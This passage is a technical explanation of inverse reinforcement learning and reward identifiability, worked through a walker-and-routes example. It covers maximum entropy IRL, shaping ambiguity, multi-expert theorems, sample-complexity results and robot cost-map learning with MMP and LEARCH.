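Route B now costs 6 instead of 14. The other totals also fall by 8, to 0 for A, 17 for C and 2 for D, so the gaps between routes don't change. But every step of route A now has zero cost, and a step on any other route has a cost only if it leaves the best way to the goal from that point. These new costs are the empty explanation from the beginning, that she wanted to do what she did. They are a shaped version of her true costs, and no record of her trips from this start to this goal could distinguish the two.

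A linear cost can include shaping only if its features can express the added terms. Road and grass can't express the costs in the table, because one grass step costs 6 and the next costs 0. They can't express any other shaping on this map either, because the change to the weights would have to add the same amount to all four routes. Routes A and D have eight and ten road cells and no grass, so changing the road weight would add different amounts to them. With the road weight fixed, changing the grass weight would change the cost of B, which has grass, but not the cost of A or D.

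Other features do allow it. One is the earlier example of the bridge that every route crosses once, because changing its weight is equivalent to giving every place before the bridge one potential and every place after it another. Another is height gained, with descent counted as negative. All routes between two points have the same net climb, so we cannot infer from the walker's choices how much weight she gives to each metre of it.

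A short feature list therefore removes a lot of ambiguity, but only by assuming that the list is right. Suppose a different walker minds grass no more than road but dislikes a steep bank on routes B and C, which adds 9 to the cost of each. Her four routes cost 8, 15, 14 and 10, so she too takes A. An observer who has listed only road and grass will wrongly conclude that grass is at least twice as bad as road for her, and he will find no evidence against this in the record.

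### An expert who sometimes errs

So far the walker has always taken her cheapest route. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2008, assumes that she takes every route with some probability. It looks for a distribution over paths whose average feature counts equal the expert's. Among all such distributions it takes the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads its probability most evenly. If moves always succeed, the answer has the form

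$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{-w\cdot F(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{-w\cdot F(\xi')}}.$$

This gives a unique answer, which matching feature counts alone did not. It selects the mixture that takes A, B, C and D about 23, 27, 29 and 21 per cent of the time from all the mixtures that average five road cells and two grass cells.

The formula also makes mistakes informative. With weights $(1,5)$, the walker takes A on 87.9 per cent of her walks, D on 11.9 per cent and B on 0.2 per cent. She takes C about once in 27 million walks. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference in cost, so an observer who knows these shares can solve for the weights:

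$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(D)}=10r-8r=2,\qquad \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=(4r+2g)-8r=6 .$$

The first equation gives $r=1$, and the second then gives $g=5$. The solution is now a single point instead of a cone, because an expert who errs makes high-cost mistakes less often than low-cost ones and so reveals how much the costs differ.

To recover the size of the weights, the observer also has to know how erratic her choices are. If route probabilities are proportional to $e^{-C(\xi)/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the noise, then weights of $(2,10)$ with noise 2 give the same probabilities as $(1,5)$ with noise 1. Someone who cares twice as much about everything but chooses twice as carelessly therefore behaves the same way. The data determine only the weights divided by the noise, which is enough to recover the ratio of 5 but not to compare how strongly two people feel.

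The method also depends on the record containing errors. Suppose the record contains only route A. Weights of $(1,5)$ give A a probability of 87.9 per cent, $(2,10)$ gives it 98.2 per cent, and $(10,50)$ more than 99.9999 per cent. Without a penalty on their size, the best-fitting weights grow without bound. Large weights with other ratios also fit the record closely, since $(10,30)$ gives A more than 99.9999 per cent too. If we cap the length of the weight vector and gradually raise the cap, the best-fitting ratio approaches 3, the same as with a fixed margin of 1. For an expert who never errs, the maximum entropy method is therefore another rule for choosing weights from the cone.

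Even a noisy expert can leave a record like this. This walker has an 80 per cent chance of never stepping on grass in 100 walks. If she never did, the estimate of her road weight would still be reasonable, because she would have taken D about a dozen times, but nothing would limit the estimate of her grass weight.

### One free number per state

Two features and three informative routes gave as many equations as unknowns. With a separate number for every state and action, a soft-optimal expert leaves some freedom, and Cao and colleagues describe it exactly. Their expert maximises the expected total of her rewards plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of her action probabilities, so she gets a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Her best policy is

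$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda},\qquad Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

$V(s)$ is the best total she can expect from state $s$, including the bonus, and $Q(s,a)$ is what she can expect if she takes action $a$ first. The policy gives every action a positive probability. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, it approaches the policy of an ordinary optimal expert.

Their first theorem starts from an observed policy with all probabilities positive. Choose any function $v$ that gives each state a number. Then exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy and $v$ its value function:

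$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Half of the proof shows that every reward that explains the policy fits the formula. Taking logarithms of the policy gives $\lambda\log\pi=Q-V$, and solving for $R$ gives the formula with $V$ in place of $v$.

The other half shows that an arbitrary $v$ really is the value function of the reward built from it. Let $g(s)=(V(s)-v(s))/\lambda$ be the scaled difference between the true value function and the chosen one. Substituting the reward into the equation for $V$ leaves

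$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)g(s')} .$$

At the state where $g$ is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at least $e^{\gamma\min g}$, so $\min g\ge\gamma\min g$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the minimum can't be negative. The same argument at the state where $g$ is largest shows that the maximum can't be positive. So $g$ is zero everywhere and $V=v$.

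Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and $n$ remain free. On a map of 100 by 100 cells with four moves, an exact record of the policy supplies 30,000 numbers for 40,000 unknowns. The terms in $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi=-v$, averaged over the next state. One of the $n$ free numbers is harmless, because a constant $v$ adds the same constant to every reward. The others confound the expert's immediate reward with the reward she expects later.

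The walker who chooses between the road and the lawn each minute shows this. A minute on the road costs her 1 and a minute on the lawn costs 5. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing the lawn costs her an extra $0.9\times4=3.6$, since her options afterwards are the same either way. With noise 1, she therefore chooses the road 97.3 per cent of the time, wherever she is. Suppose that being in either place costs another walker nothing, but the act of choosing the lawn immediately costs him 3.6. He also chooses the road 97.3 per cent of the time, so the observer can't distinguish the two.

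### Two discount factors, or two environments

Observing a less patient person with the same costs would show which dislike explains the behaviour. Suppose $\gamma=0.5$. If the person dislikes being on the lawn, the cost at the time of choosing is only $0.5\times4=2$, and the road's share of choices falls to 88.1 per cent. If the person dislikes the act of choosing the lawn, the cost is still 3.6 and the share stays at 97.3 per cent. The shaping term contains $\gamma$, so a potential that has no effect on behaviour under one discount factor generally has an effect under another.

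A change in where actions lead can do the same. Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds for every MDP with the same states and discount factor, as long as the shaped cost of a move depends on where the move ends. Cao and colleagues instead attach the cost to a state and an action, and a shaped cost of this kind is correct only while that action keeps leading to the same states.

Cao and colleagues' second theorem covers two soft-optimal experts who face the same rewards but differ in discount factor, or act in environments with different transition probabilities. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, each expert's policy leaves one free number per state, which makes $2n$ unknowns. The two formulas for the shared reward must agree for every state and action, which gives $nk$ equations. These equations always leave constants free. If they leave nothing else free, Cao and colleagues call the pair "value-distinguishing",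 and the two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant, provided some reward fits both. In linear-quadratic problems of the kind Kalman studied, they find that two different discount factors are always enough.

Even when the solution is unique, an observer may not be able to find it accurately. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. For example, two experts with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 satisfy the theorem's conditions in the road-and-lawn example, but if both dislike the lawn, they would choose the road 97.3 and 97.4 per cent of the time.

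Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. They stack the transition matrices of the two environments into one matrix, and the reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2n-1$. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. Because even small changes to a matrix can change its rank, they also give a safe version of the test for an observer who has only estimated the transitions. It requires the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed a multiple of the estimation error. With four actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, that multiple is about 2.5.

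One expert can be enough if the observer assumes more. If he knows that the reward depends only on the place and not on the action, he can calculate it from the walker's 97.3 per cent, because the log-odds are 3.6 and $3.6/0.9=4$. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which this works. It fails, for example, for a person who must alternate between home and work. Adding an amount to the rewards at home and subtracting that amount divided by $\gamma$ from the rewards at work changes none of her decisions.

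A deadline can also provide the contrast, if the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. A walker who dislikes being on the lawn makes her last choice at random, because no time is left to spend there, while a walker who dislikes the act of choosing the lawn still avoids it.

Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered from any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for states that include an exogenous variable, one that evolves regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. If it rains on all of a walker's routes, we can't tell from her choice of route whether she hates rain. In their test on a windy grid with 400 states, adding experts who faced different winds narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts, and adding more did not narrow it further.

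This ambiguity can be harmless. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with two experts gives optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. On the windy grid, four experts were enough to get optimal behaviour under any other distribution of winds, even though nobody could recover the reward itself.

The same paper shows that assuming a short list of reward features can make recovery possible. In a standard model, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates outside its control. The model has 400 states, so recovery requires a rank of 799, but observing two firms that face different volatility gives a rank of only 552. If the observer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the corresponding matrix has full rank and the three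 weights can be recovered exactly. The result depends on that assumption, which economists can at least defend here, since sales and remaining capital are in the firm's accounts.

### New maps for an expert who never errs

For an expert who always takes the lowest-cost route, a second environment gives inequalities instead of equations. The walker refused the shortcut of four road cells and one grass cell, which already raised the lower bound on her ratio of grass cost to road cost, $g/r$, from 2 to 4. Suppose that on another map she can cross either eight road cells or two road cells and one grass cell. If she chooses the route with grass, then $2r+g\le 8r$, so the ratio is at most 6.

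The acceptance sets the upper limit of the range. After two walks, the wedge has shrunk from 27 degrees to less than 5, and MMP's answer of $(2,5)$, which would send a robot down the shortcut, lies outside it. But if MMP also learns from the new maps, using all three demonstrations, counting cells for the loss and allowing no slack, its answer becomes $(3.5,\,15)$. The same rule now gives a ratio of 4.29 instead of 2.5. The choice of a single ratio is still arbitrary, but only within the range from 4 to 6.

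If the observer can design the maps, he can keep halving the range. Eight further choices would narrow it from 2 to less than 0.01. Amin and Singh prove a general version for an optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state. Their experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, and proceeds in two stages:

1. Find the best and the worst state by a knockout tournament. In each round, pair the remaining candidates and let the agent either stay in one state or move to the other, which shows which of the two it prefers.
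2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjust $\alpha$ until the agent is close to indifferent.

One environment can hold the offers for all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, seven rounds find the best state, seven find the worst and seven more set the gambles. These experiments recover the full reward function except for its scale and an added constant, which no experiment could determine for this kind of expert.

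Amin and Singh call this experimenter unrealistic, because nobody can rearrange the world at will. They also study an experimenter who can only choose from a given list of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. In one example, an agent always walks to a square $x$, and the experimenter wants to know whether it also values a square $y$. Walling off some paths shows that it does. Another maze shows that the agent prefers $y$ when reaching $x$ takes at least 11 steps and reaching $y$ takes at most four. They propose always choosing the maze guaranteed to remove the most volume from the consistent set. This strategy does almost as well as the best possible one while needing only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

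For soft-optimal experts, by contrast, Cao and colleagues typically need only two environments, which don't need careful design. The difference is entirely due to noise in the expert's behaviour, because the frequency of mistakes measures the differences in cost that Amin and Singh have to find by repeated halving. These results don't establish how well real people fit either model.

### Ambiguity that makes no difference

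An observer who only wants a robot for the original four-route map has no use for the new maps, since every weight vector inside the wedge gives route A. Skalse and colleagues build this into a general framework. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce in unlimited amounts, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the user wants to compute from the reward. The data are good enough if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

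for all pairs of rewards. With the walker's route on the original map as $f$ and her route on the map with the shortcut as $g$, the implication fails, because $(1,3)$ and $(1,5)$ agree on the first and differ on the second. The framework makes "is the reward identifiable?" a question about a purpose. It also shows that processing can't repair data. If two rewards produce the same data, anything computed from the data will be the same for both.

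The theorems describe what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the cost function in a fixed environment. One kind is noisy comparisons, in which a person chooses between two paths and picks the better one more reliably when the difference in value is larger. The amount of noise is known.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly these actions optimal |
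| A soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping; moving reward between possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of paths | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole paths | The same as for noisy comparisons of whole paths, and positive rescaling |

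The first row allows by far the most changes to the cost function. These include all potential-shaping changes, and also changes like the one from $(1,5)$ to $(1,100)$, which alter how much worse the other actions are. A soft-optimal policy rules out this second kind.

Comparing parts of paths also rules out shaping, because the potentials cancel only over a whole journey. In the table of shaped costs for route B, the first grass step costs 6 and the second costs 0. If asked to compare them, the walker would say she minds the two steps equally, which would rule out the shaped version.

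Noisy answers give more information about costs than perfect ones. If the walker compares one road step with one grass step, her noise-free answer is always that road is better, whether grass costs her 2 or 200. With noise 1 and a cost difference of 4, she gives the wrong answer 1.8 per cent of the time, so the difference can be calculated from her error rate. This requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and enough answers to measure that rate.

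When chance is involved, knowing the order of the routes' costs but not their sizes may not be enough to choose the best action. Walkers with weights $(1,\,3.5)$ and $(1,5)$ both rank the four routes in the same order: A, D, B, C. Suppose they are offered a choice between route D and a coin toss between A and B. For the first walker, the toss has an expected cost of 9.5 against 10 for D, so she should toss. For the second, the toss has an expected cost of 11, so she should take D.

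Most of these sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues name error-free comparisons as the notable exception. Transfer to a new environment is much more demanding. They prove that when the reward depends on the next state, the data place no limit on the learned reward wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments. Suppose that in the park where the observer collects his data, one step in ten on wet grass ends in a slip. He could raise the cost of slipping by 9 and lower the cost of staying upright by 1 without changing the average cost of a step, so the walker would behave the same. In a park where half of all steps end in a slip, the same change raises the average cost by 4, and a larger change of this kind could raise it by any amount. The problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state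 and action, as Cao and colleagues assume. Experiments are needed to show whether learned rewards transfer in practice.

The theorems also show when combining sources helps. If each of two sources can distinguish some rewards that the other can't, together they leave less ambiguity than either alone. But Skalse and colleagues observe that, in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities. They suggest collecting data from several environments, which is consistent with the results on multiple experts.

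### Continuous states and limited records

Most of these results assume finitely many states and unlimited data, but recent work relaxes both assumptions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) extends the description of the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour to continuous states, such as positions and speeds. The formula is the same, except that a free function of the state replaces the one free number per state.

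Belomestny and colleagues then pick a single reward from this family by a least-squares criterion, which weights each state and action by how often the expert visits it. They prove bounds on how far an estimate from a limited record can be from this reward. The bounds account for errors in the estimated policy and, when the transitions are unknown, for errors in approximating them. They say that their criterion selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. A small error bound therefore means that the estimate is close to the representative, but the expert's own reward may be elsewhere in the family.

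For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error between the estimated weights and the best-fitting ones shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. They assume a soft-optimal model with a fixed number of steps, and their results cover continuous states and actions. If the expert is soft-optimal for some weights, the best-fitting weights are her own. They also prove that when moves always succeed, no estimator can do better than this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

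The theorem requires every direction in weight space to affect behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two weight vectors give the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ along a direction in which the fitting criterion is flat. These flat directions are the same for all weight vectors, so an engineer can look for them before knowing anything about the expert. Changing the weight on the bridge that every route crosses is one flat direction, and trading weight between grass and shade is another when all the grass lies in the shade.

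Their error measure counts errors more heavily in directions where the criterion curves more steeply, which are the directions that affect behaviour most. On the four-route map with noise 1, the expected squared error by this measure is about $2/n$ for large $n$, whatever the true weights are. The errors in the individual weights are very uneven. For weights of $(1,5)$ and 10,000 walks, the standard error is about 0.015 for road and 0.11 for grass, because the walker often takes the detour D but crosses the grass on only about 22 of those walks. If her grass weight were 10 instead of 5, she would cross the grass about once in 10 million walks, and estimating that weight with the same standard error would take about 200 million walks.

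## Experiments on recovered costs and the behaviour they produce

The theorems describe what can be recovered from unlimited data. An engineer can't use them to work out how wrong the weights will be after 50 demonstrations, or whether the error will change what a robot does. An experimenter can measure both in simulation by choosing a true cost, computing an expert's behaviour from it and giving the learner only that behaviour. With a human expert the true cost is unknown, so the experimenter can score only the behaviour that the recovered cost produces.

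Errors in weights and errors in behaviour need separate measures. On the four-route map, MMP's weights of $(2,5)$ point about 10 degrees away from the walker's $(1,5)$, but the robot still takes her route, so its behaviour has no error. Once the shortcut opens, the robot uses the same weights and takes a route that costs 12.5 per cent more, under her weights, than the cheapest one available.

### Choosing items with hidden costs

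Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several ways of choosing from the consistent set. Their simulated expert sees six items, each with a hidden cost, and picks the lowest-cost combination that meets four requirements. The requirements change between examples, so each example is a different problem. The researchers used ten true cost vectors, drawing every cost uniformly between 0 and 1. For each vector, they trained the learners on up to 100 examples and tested them on 100 new ones.

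The paper tracks three measures as the number of examples grows:

- the distance between the learned and true cost vectors, after normalising both;
- the average difference between the learner's decisions and the expert's on the new examples;
- the extra cost of the learner's decisions by the true costs, relative to what the expert's decisions cost.

The learned costs generally moved closer to the true ones with more examples. The incenter clearly outperformed both the circumcenter and plain feasibility, which accepts any non-zero vector in the consistent set, on all three measures. Two variants that fit an ellipsoidal cone instead of a circular one did about as well as the incenter, but their results took 915 and 1,345 seconds to compute, compared with 98 for the incenter. The feasibility results took 69 seconds and the circumcenter results 1,323.

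All of these methods choose from the cone of costs that fit the training examples, so checking them on the training data could not distinguish them. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that the better methods succeed because they stay in the interior of the cone, whereas the circumcenter can lie on its boundary.

Part of the advantage may come from how the experiment draws the true costs. Suppose we draw many walkers' road and grass weights evenly between 0 and 1 and keep only those who take route A. The centre of the wedge, $(1,\,4.24)$, misses the true direction by 6.7 degrees on average. MMP's $(2,5)$ misses it by 9 degrees, and the two edges miss it by about 13 and 14. A central guess does well when the true direction is equally likely to be on either side of it. If most people who took route A disliked grass only just enough to choose that route, a guess near the lower edge would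 do better.

A second experiment made the expert inconsistent. Before each training decision, the simulation added fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the expert's costs. The true costs ranged from −1 to 1. With this noise, most likely no single cost vector fits all the examples. The learners used slack, and the best one combined it with a margin equal to the distance between the two decisions, which is close to MMP with a different loss. This method and its ellipsoidal version again did best on all three measures. A similar method without the margin did worse and took about as long, at 230 seconds compared with 241 for the method with the margin.

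All the learners reproduced the expert less well here than in the first experiment. The paper attributes this to the noise, but the task had also grown from six items and four requirements to ten items and eight requirements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

In a third experiment, half of the twelve decisions were amounts between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. The margin methods again performed best. Requiring margins for the amounts as well as the yes-or-no decisions improved results slightly, mainly with very few examples, but raised the running time from 694 to 7,060 seconds.

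These results support using margins to estimate weights, but the setting was favourable. The expert's cost was a weighted sum of the features used by the learner, and the learner was given every constraint. An observer who omitted one of the six items would have had no such guarantee.

### Two experts with exactly known policies

Rolland and colleagues tested the theorem that two soft-optimal experts can reveal a reward up to a constant. Their main test used a 10 by 10 grid with four moves. With probability $\alpha$, a move goes to a random neighbouring cell. One expert faced $\alpha=0.2$ and the other $\alpha=0.4$, both with a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward was a value for each cell minus 30 for a move right, 20 for down, 10 for left and nothing for up.

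The learner received both experts' exact action probabilities instead of demonstrations. The algorithm solved the equations from the theorem and found a reward that differed from the true reward by the same constant for every state and action. The result was the same for two experts with different discount factors on the same grid. It was also the same when the true reward depended only on the cell, although the learner did not have this information.

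The constant doesn't affect behaviour here, so both errors were effectively zero. The test confirms that the algebra works and can be computed for 100 states. It doesn't show how well the method performs with a short record, or with people whose mistakes follow another pattern. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans don't follow their idealised model. They extend the identifiability result to a wider class of regularised experts, but leave open whether this class describes real behaviour any better.

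On the windy grid mentioned earlier, the reward recovered from four experts was wrong, but under new winds it produced the same policy as the true reward. An error of this kind can be harmless, just as a mistaken cost for rain doesn't change the choice of route if the rain falls equally on every route.

The investment model gave a similar result. The two observed firms faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. Without the feature list, the learner found a wrong reward that still produced the optimal policy for a firm with a standard deviation of 0.6. With the list, it also recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

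### The number of demonstrations recovery can take

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) used finite records instead of the exact policies available in simulation. They studied a harder problem, in which the expert's reward may change over time. Their agent spends 50 steps on a 5 by 5 grid with a home and a source of water. It might explore at first, then become thirsty and head for the water, and finally go home.

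With 25 cells, five actions and 50 steps, there are 6,250 unknown rewards. The agent's exact policy leaves 1,250 of them free, one for each cell at each step. Shehab and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends an interval for as long as one constant reward explains the behaviour, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes.

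In the test, the reward changed at five random moments. The paper scores the recovered intervals with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guesses. The figures are averages over ten reward functions.

| Recorded trajectories | Changes found (true number: 5) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.393 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.726 |
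| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.881 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |

These are very large numbers for a grid of 25 cells. One reason is that the method estimates separate action probabilities for each cell at each of the 50 steps. With 200,000 trajectories, there are about 8,000 visits on average to each cell at each step. To allow for sampling error, the method accepts any reward that fits the estimated log-probabilities within a tolerance. By the paper's formula, the tolerance for an action the agent takes 20 per cent of the time is about 0.14 after 8,000 visits and 0.02 after 320,000. The smallest change in the experiment altered each reward by at most 0.1, so it could easily fall within the larger tolerance.

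With less data, the method therefore reports fewer changes than occurred. Shehab and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an uncertain learner settles for a simpler explanation. But an observer with 200,000 trajectories would conclude that the agent's reward changed once, when it changed five times. The index also measures only the timing of the changes, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that the recovered rewards are close to the true ones.

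A second experiment instead assumed that the reward at every step is a combination of a few features. The true features were being at home and being at the water, and their weights drifted at random. The learner had to find both the features and the weights. In the paper's plots, the estimates of both are close to the truth, and closer than those of an earlier method called dynamic IRL. Dynamic IRL received far fewer demonstrations because it couldn't handle as many, although it still had five times as many as its original paper reports.

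Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing their weights, then standardised the weights to remove differences of shift and scale. This was necessary because the same reward can be described in many ways. For example, a reward of 3 for home and 1 for water can also be written as a weight of 2 on "home plus water" and a weight of 1 on "home minus water". Someone observing a real agent would not have the true features to align with, and could easily mistake the second description for a different set of preferences.

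### Rewards in changed surroundings

Transfer tests measure whether a learned reward gives the right behaviour after the dynamics change. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced an early method for learning such rewards, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in 2018. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and derives a reward from the classifier. As Shehab and colleagues describe it, the method is designed to find a reward that generalises across environments, often one that depends only on the state.

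The earlier example of the road and the lawn shows why this choice matters. One person dislikes being on the lawn and another dislikes the act of choosing it, and both choose the road 97.3 per cent of the time. If a gardener sends half of the people who choose the lawn back to the road, the first person's extra cost of choosing the lawn halves from 3.6 to 1.8, and that person chooses the road 85.8 per cent of the time. The second person still chooses it 97.3 per cent of the time. A learner limited to state-based rewards predicts 85.8 per cent for both, which is wrong for the second person. In the grid test by Rolland and colleagues, which deducted 30 for moving right, no state-based reward could represent the true reward.

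Shehab and colleagues ran a more recent transfer test. They gave each learner the agent's exact optimal policy on the open grid, and each learner produced a reward. They then computed the best policy for that reward on two altered grids, one with barriers between some cells and one with sticky cells where every action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. The score is the log-likelihood of behaviour generated with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

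| Policy used on the new grid | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Optimal for the few-feature reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Optimal for the dynamic IRL reward | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Optimal for a constant maximum entropy reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The few-feature reward closed 94 per cent of the gap between the old policy and the best policy on the grid with barriers, and 73 per cent on the sticky grid. Keeping the old policy worked better than using the constant reward on both grids, and better than dynamic IRL on one. A learned reward can therefore lead to worse results in a new environment than the behaviour it was learned from.

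Both of the weaker methods were limited to rewards that depend only on the state, but that doesn't explain this difference, because the true reward in this test was of that kind too. The constant reward had the true features but could not change over time as the agent's reward did. The few-feature method made fewer wrong assumptions here, though the experiment also suited it because the true reward had exactly two features. Shehab and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and the differences on the grid with barriers are small.

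### One map and two demonstrations

The experiments in the original MMP paper used real terrain and demonstrated paths, with no true cost to compare against. Ratliff and colleagues sorted the pixels of a satellite image into five colour classes. They added smoothed versions of these classes as features, so that each cell's features also described its surroundings. They then trained MMP twice, each time on a single path through one region of the map, and used an A* planner to find a route through a different region.

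*Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a project summary by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, describes two runs with different demonstrated paths. The first path followed a road. The second quickly left the road for thick vegetation and approached the goal under cover. In a new region, the planner followed roads after the first demonstration and stayed among the trees after the second. Both runs used the same image, features and algorithm, so the difference came from the demonstration.

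This check is useful because a learner that always favoured roads would have passed the first half of the test without learning anything. The check is small, though, with one path per behaviour and a result the paper shows in pictures. It also reveals little about how much the imagined traveller dislikes being seen, because any cost map that assigns trees a low enough cost relative to open ground would lead the planner to the same cover.

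The second data set came from a helicopter that scanned the ground with a laser. The features included the average and spread of elevation, reflected signal strength and colour, along with the local shape of the ground. On regions held out of training, MMP's path often matched the teacher's closely. When the two differed, MMP's path still followed efficient routes along roads and avoided buildings and grass.

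Ratliff and colleagues compared this with a classifier that predicted the next step directly from the local features and the distance and direction to the goal. The classifier chose the right next cell between 70 and 85 per cent of the time, but its paths were poor. Even if its errors were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get all eight steps of the walker's route A right only 27 per cent of the time.

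### Cost maps that look right

In the more surprising comparison, a person trained the cost function by marking areas of the laser map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned to predict these costs from the features. The trainer had the advantages of knowing how the planner worked, being able to retrain after seeing the results, and having already seen the cost maps that MMP produced on the same data. Ratliff and colleagues also tried several values for the medium cost.

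The resulting cost maps looked qualitatively correct, but on held-out data the planned paths agreed with the teacher's much less than MMP's paths did. People often judge a cost map by looking at it, which lets them check the order of the costs, such as whether grass is brighter than road and buildings are brighter than both. But the planner adds up costs along whole paths, so their ratios matter too.

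Suppose the labels on the four-route map lead to a cost of 1 for each road cell and 1.9 for each grass cell. Grass correctly has a higher cost than road, but route A costs 8 and route B costs 7.8, so the robot crosses the grass. Small errors also add up in a way that is hard to see. If a regression sets the cost of a long stretch of ground 5 per cent too low, the error over 200 cells equals the cost of 10 cells, which could easily exceed the extra cost of a detour.

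A cost map can also look wrong but still lead to good plans. A viewer would probably mistake the grass weight of 500 or the shaped costs of route B for a bug, but the robot would still take route A with either one.

MMP's training and the test both measured agreement with demonstrated paths, so the comparison doesn't show that MMP's costs were closer to anyone's real preferences. The trainer's labels might have been more accurate about how bad each kind of ground is and still have led to worse routes. The routes are what matter for a robot, so an engineer should test a cost map by planning with it.

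### From weighted sums to learned functions

Linear costs depend heavily on good features, and finding them takes engineers a lot of time. Ratliff and colleagues therefore extended MMP in *Learning to Search* to a family of algorithms called LEARCH, which can learn costs that aren't weighted sums. One iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the cost of every cell, subtract the loss and plan a path for each demonstration, as in MMP.
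2. Label the features of cells on the planned path $+1$ and those on the demonstrated path $-1$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these labels from the features. It could be linear or a neural network.
4. Add a small multiple of the regression to the logarithm of the cost function, and take the exponential to get the new costs.

The exponential keeps every cost positive, as A* requires. It also allows a much wider range of costs. Suppose flat, bare ground costs 1. If a linear cost adds 4 for a steep slope and 4 for dense bushes, steep ground with bushes costs 9. If an exponential cost instead multiplies by 5 for each, the same ground costs 25.

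In one test, the only features were blurred copies of a grey satellite image. The best linear cost that MMP found was nearly the same everywhere, so the planner simply took the shortest route. The simplest LEARCH variant, which uses the exponential of a linear function, generalised the expert's behaviour from the same demonstrations within six iterations, so linear MMP had failed because of the form of its cost function. This variant also achieved a lower validation loss than linear MMP in a more realistic problem with colour, multispectral and texture features.

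Weights mean different things in the two models. Doubling them in a linear cost doubles every cost and changes no route, but doubling them inside an exponential squares every cost, so grass that had five times the cost of road now has 25 times the cost. A comparison of what two methods have learned should therefore use the costs they assign to actual ground, put on the same scale, rather than their weights.

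### Learned costs on robots

Ratliff and colleagues report three case studies with LEARCH, two of which concern choices from a set of options. In the first of these, LEARCH learns costs for predicting the footsteps of a walking robot, such as the four-legged LittleDog. In the second, it learns costs for predicting the choice of a grasp. The paper treats both as classification problems and uses small neural networks for the regression. LEARCH succeeds when the option the teacher chose has the lowest learned cost.

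The third study concerns Crusher, an off-road vehicle from the National Robotics Engineering Center, and uses the hand-drawn paths on satellite images described at the start. Crusher drove autonomously for hundreds of kilometres through complex natural terrain, which is strong evidence that a vehicle can use learned costs outside a simulator. The driving is only weak evidence for the particular costs learned, because many other cost functions would have sent the vehicle along the same tracks.

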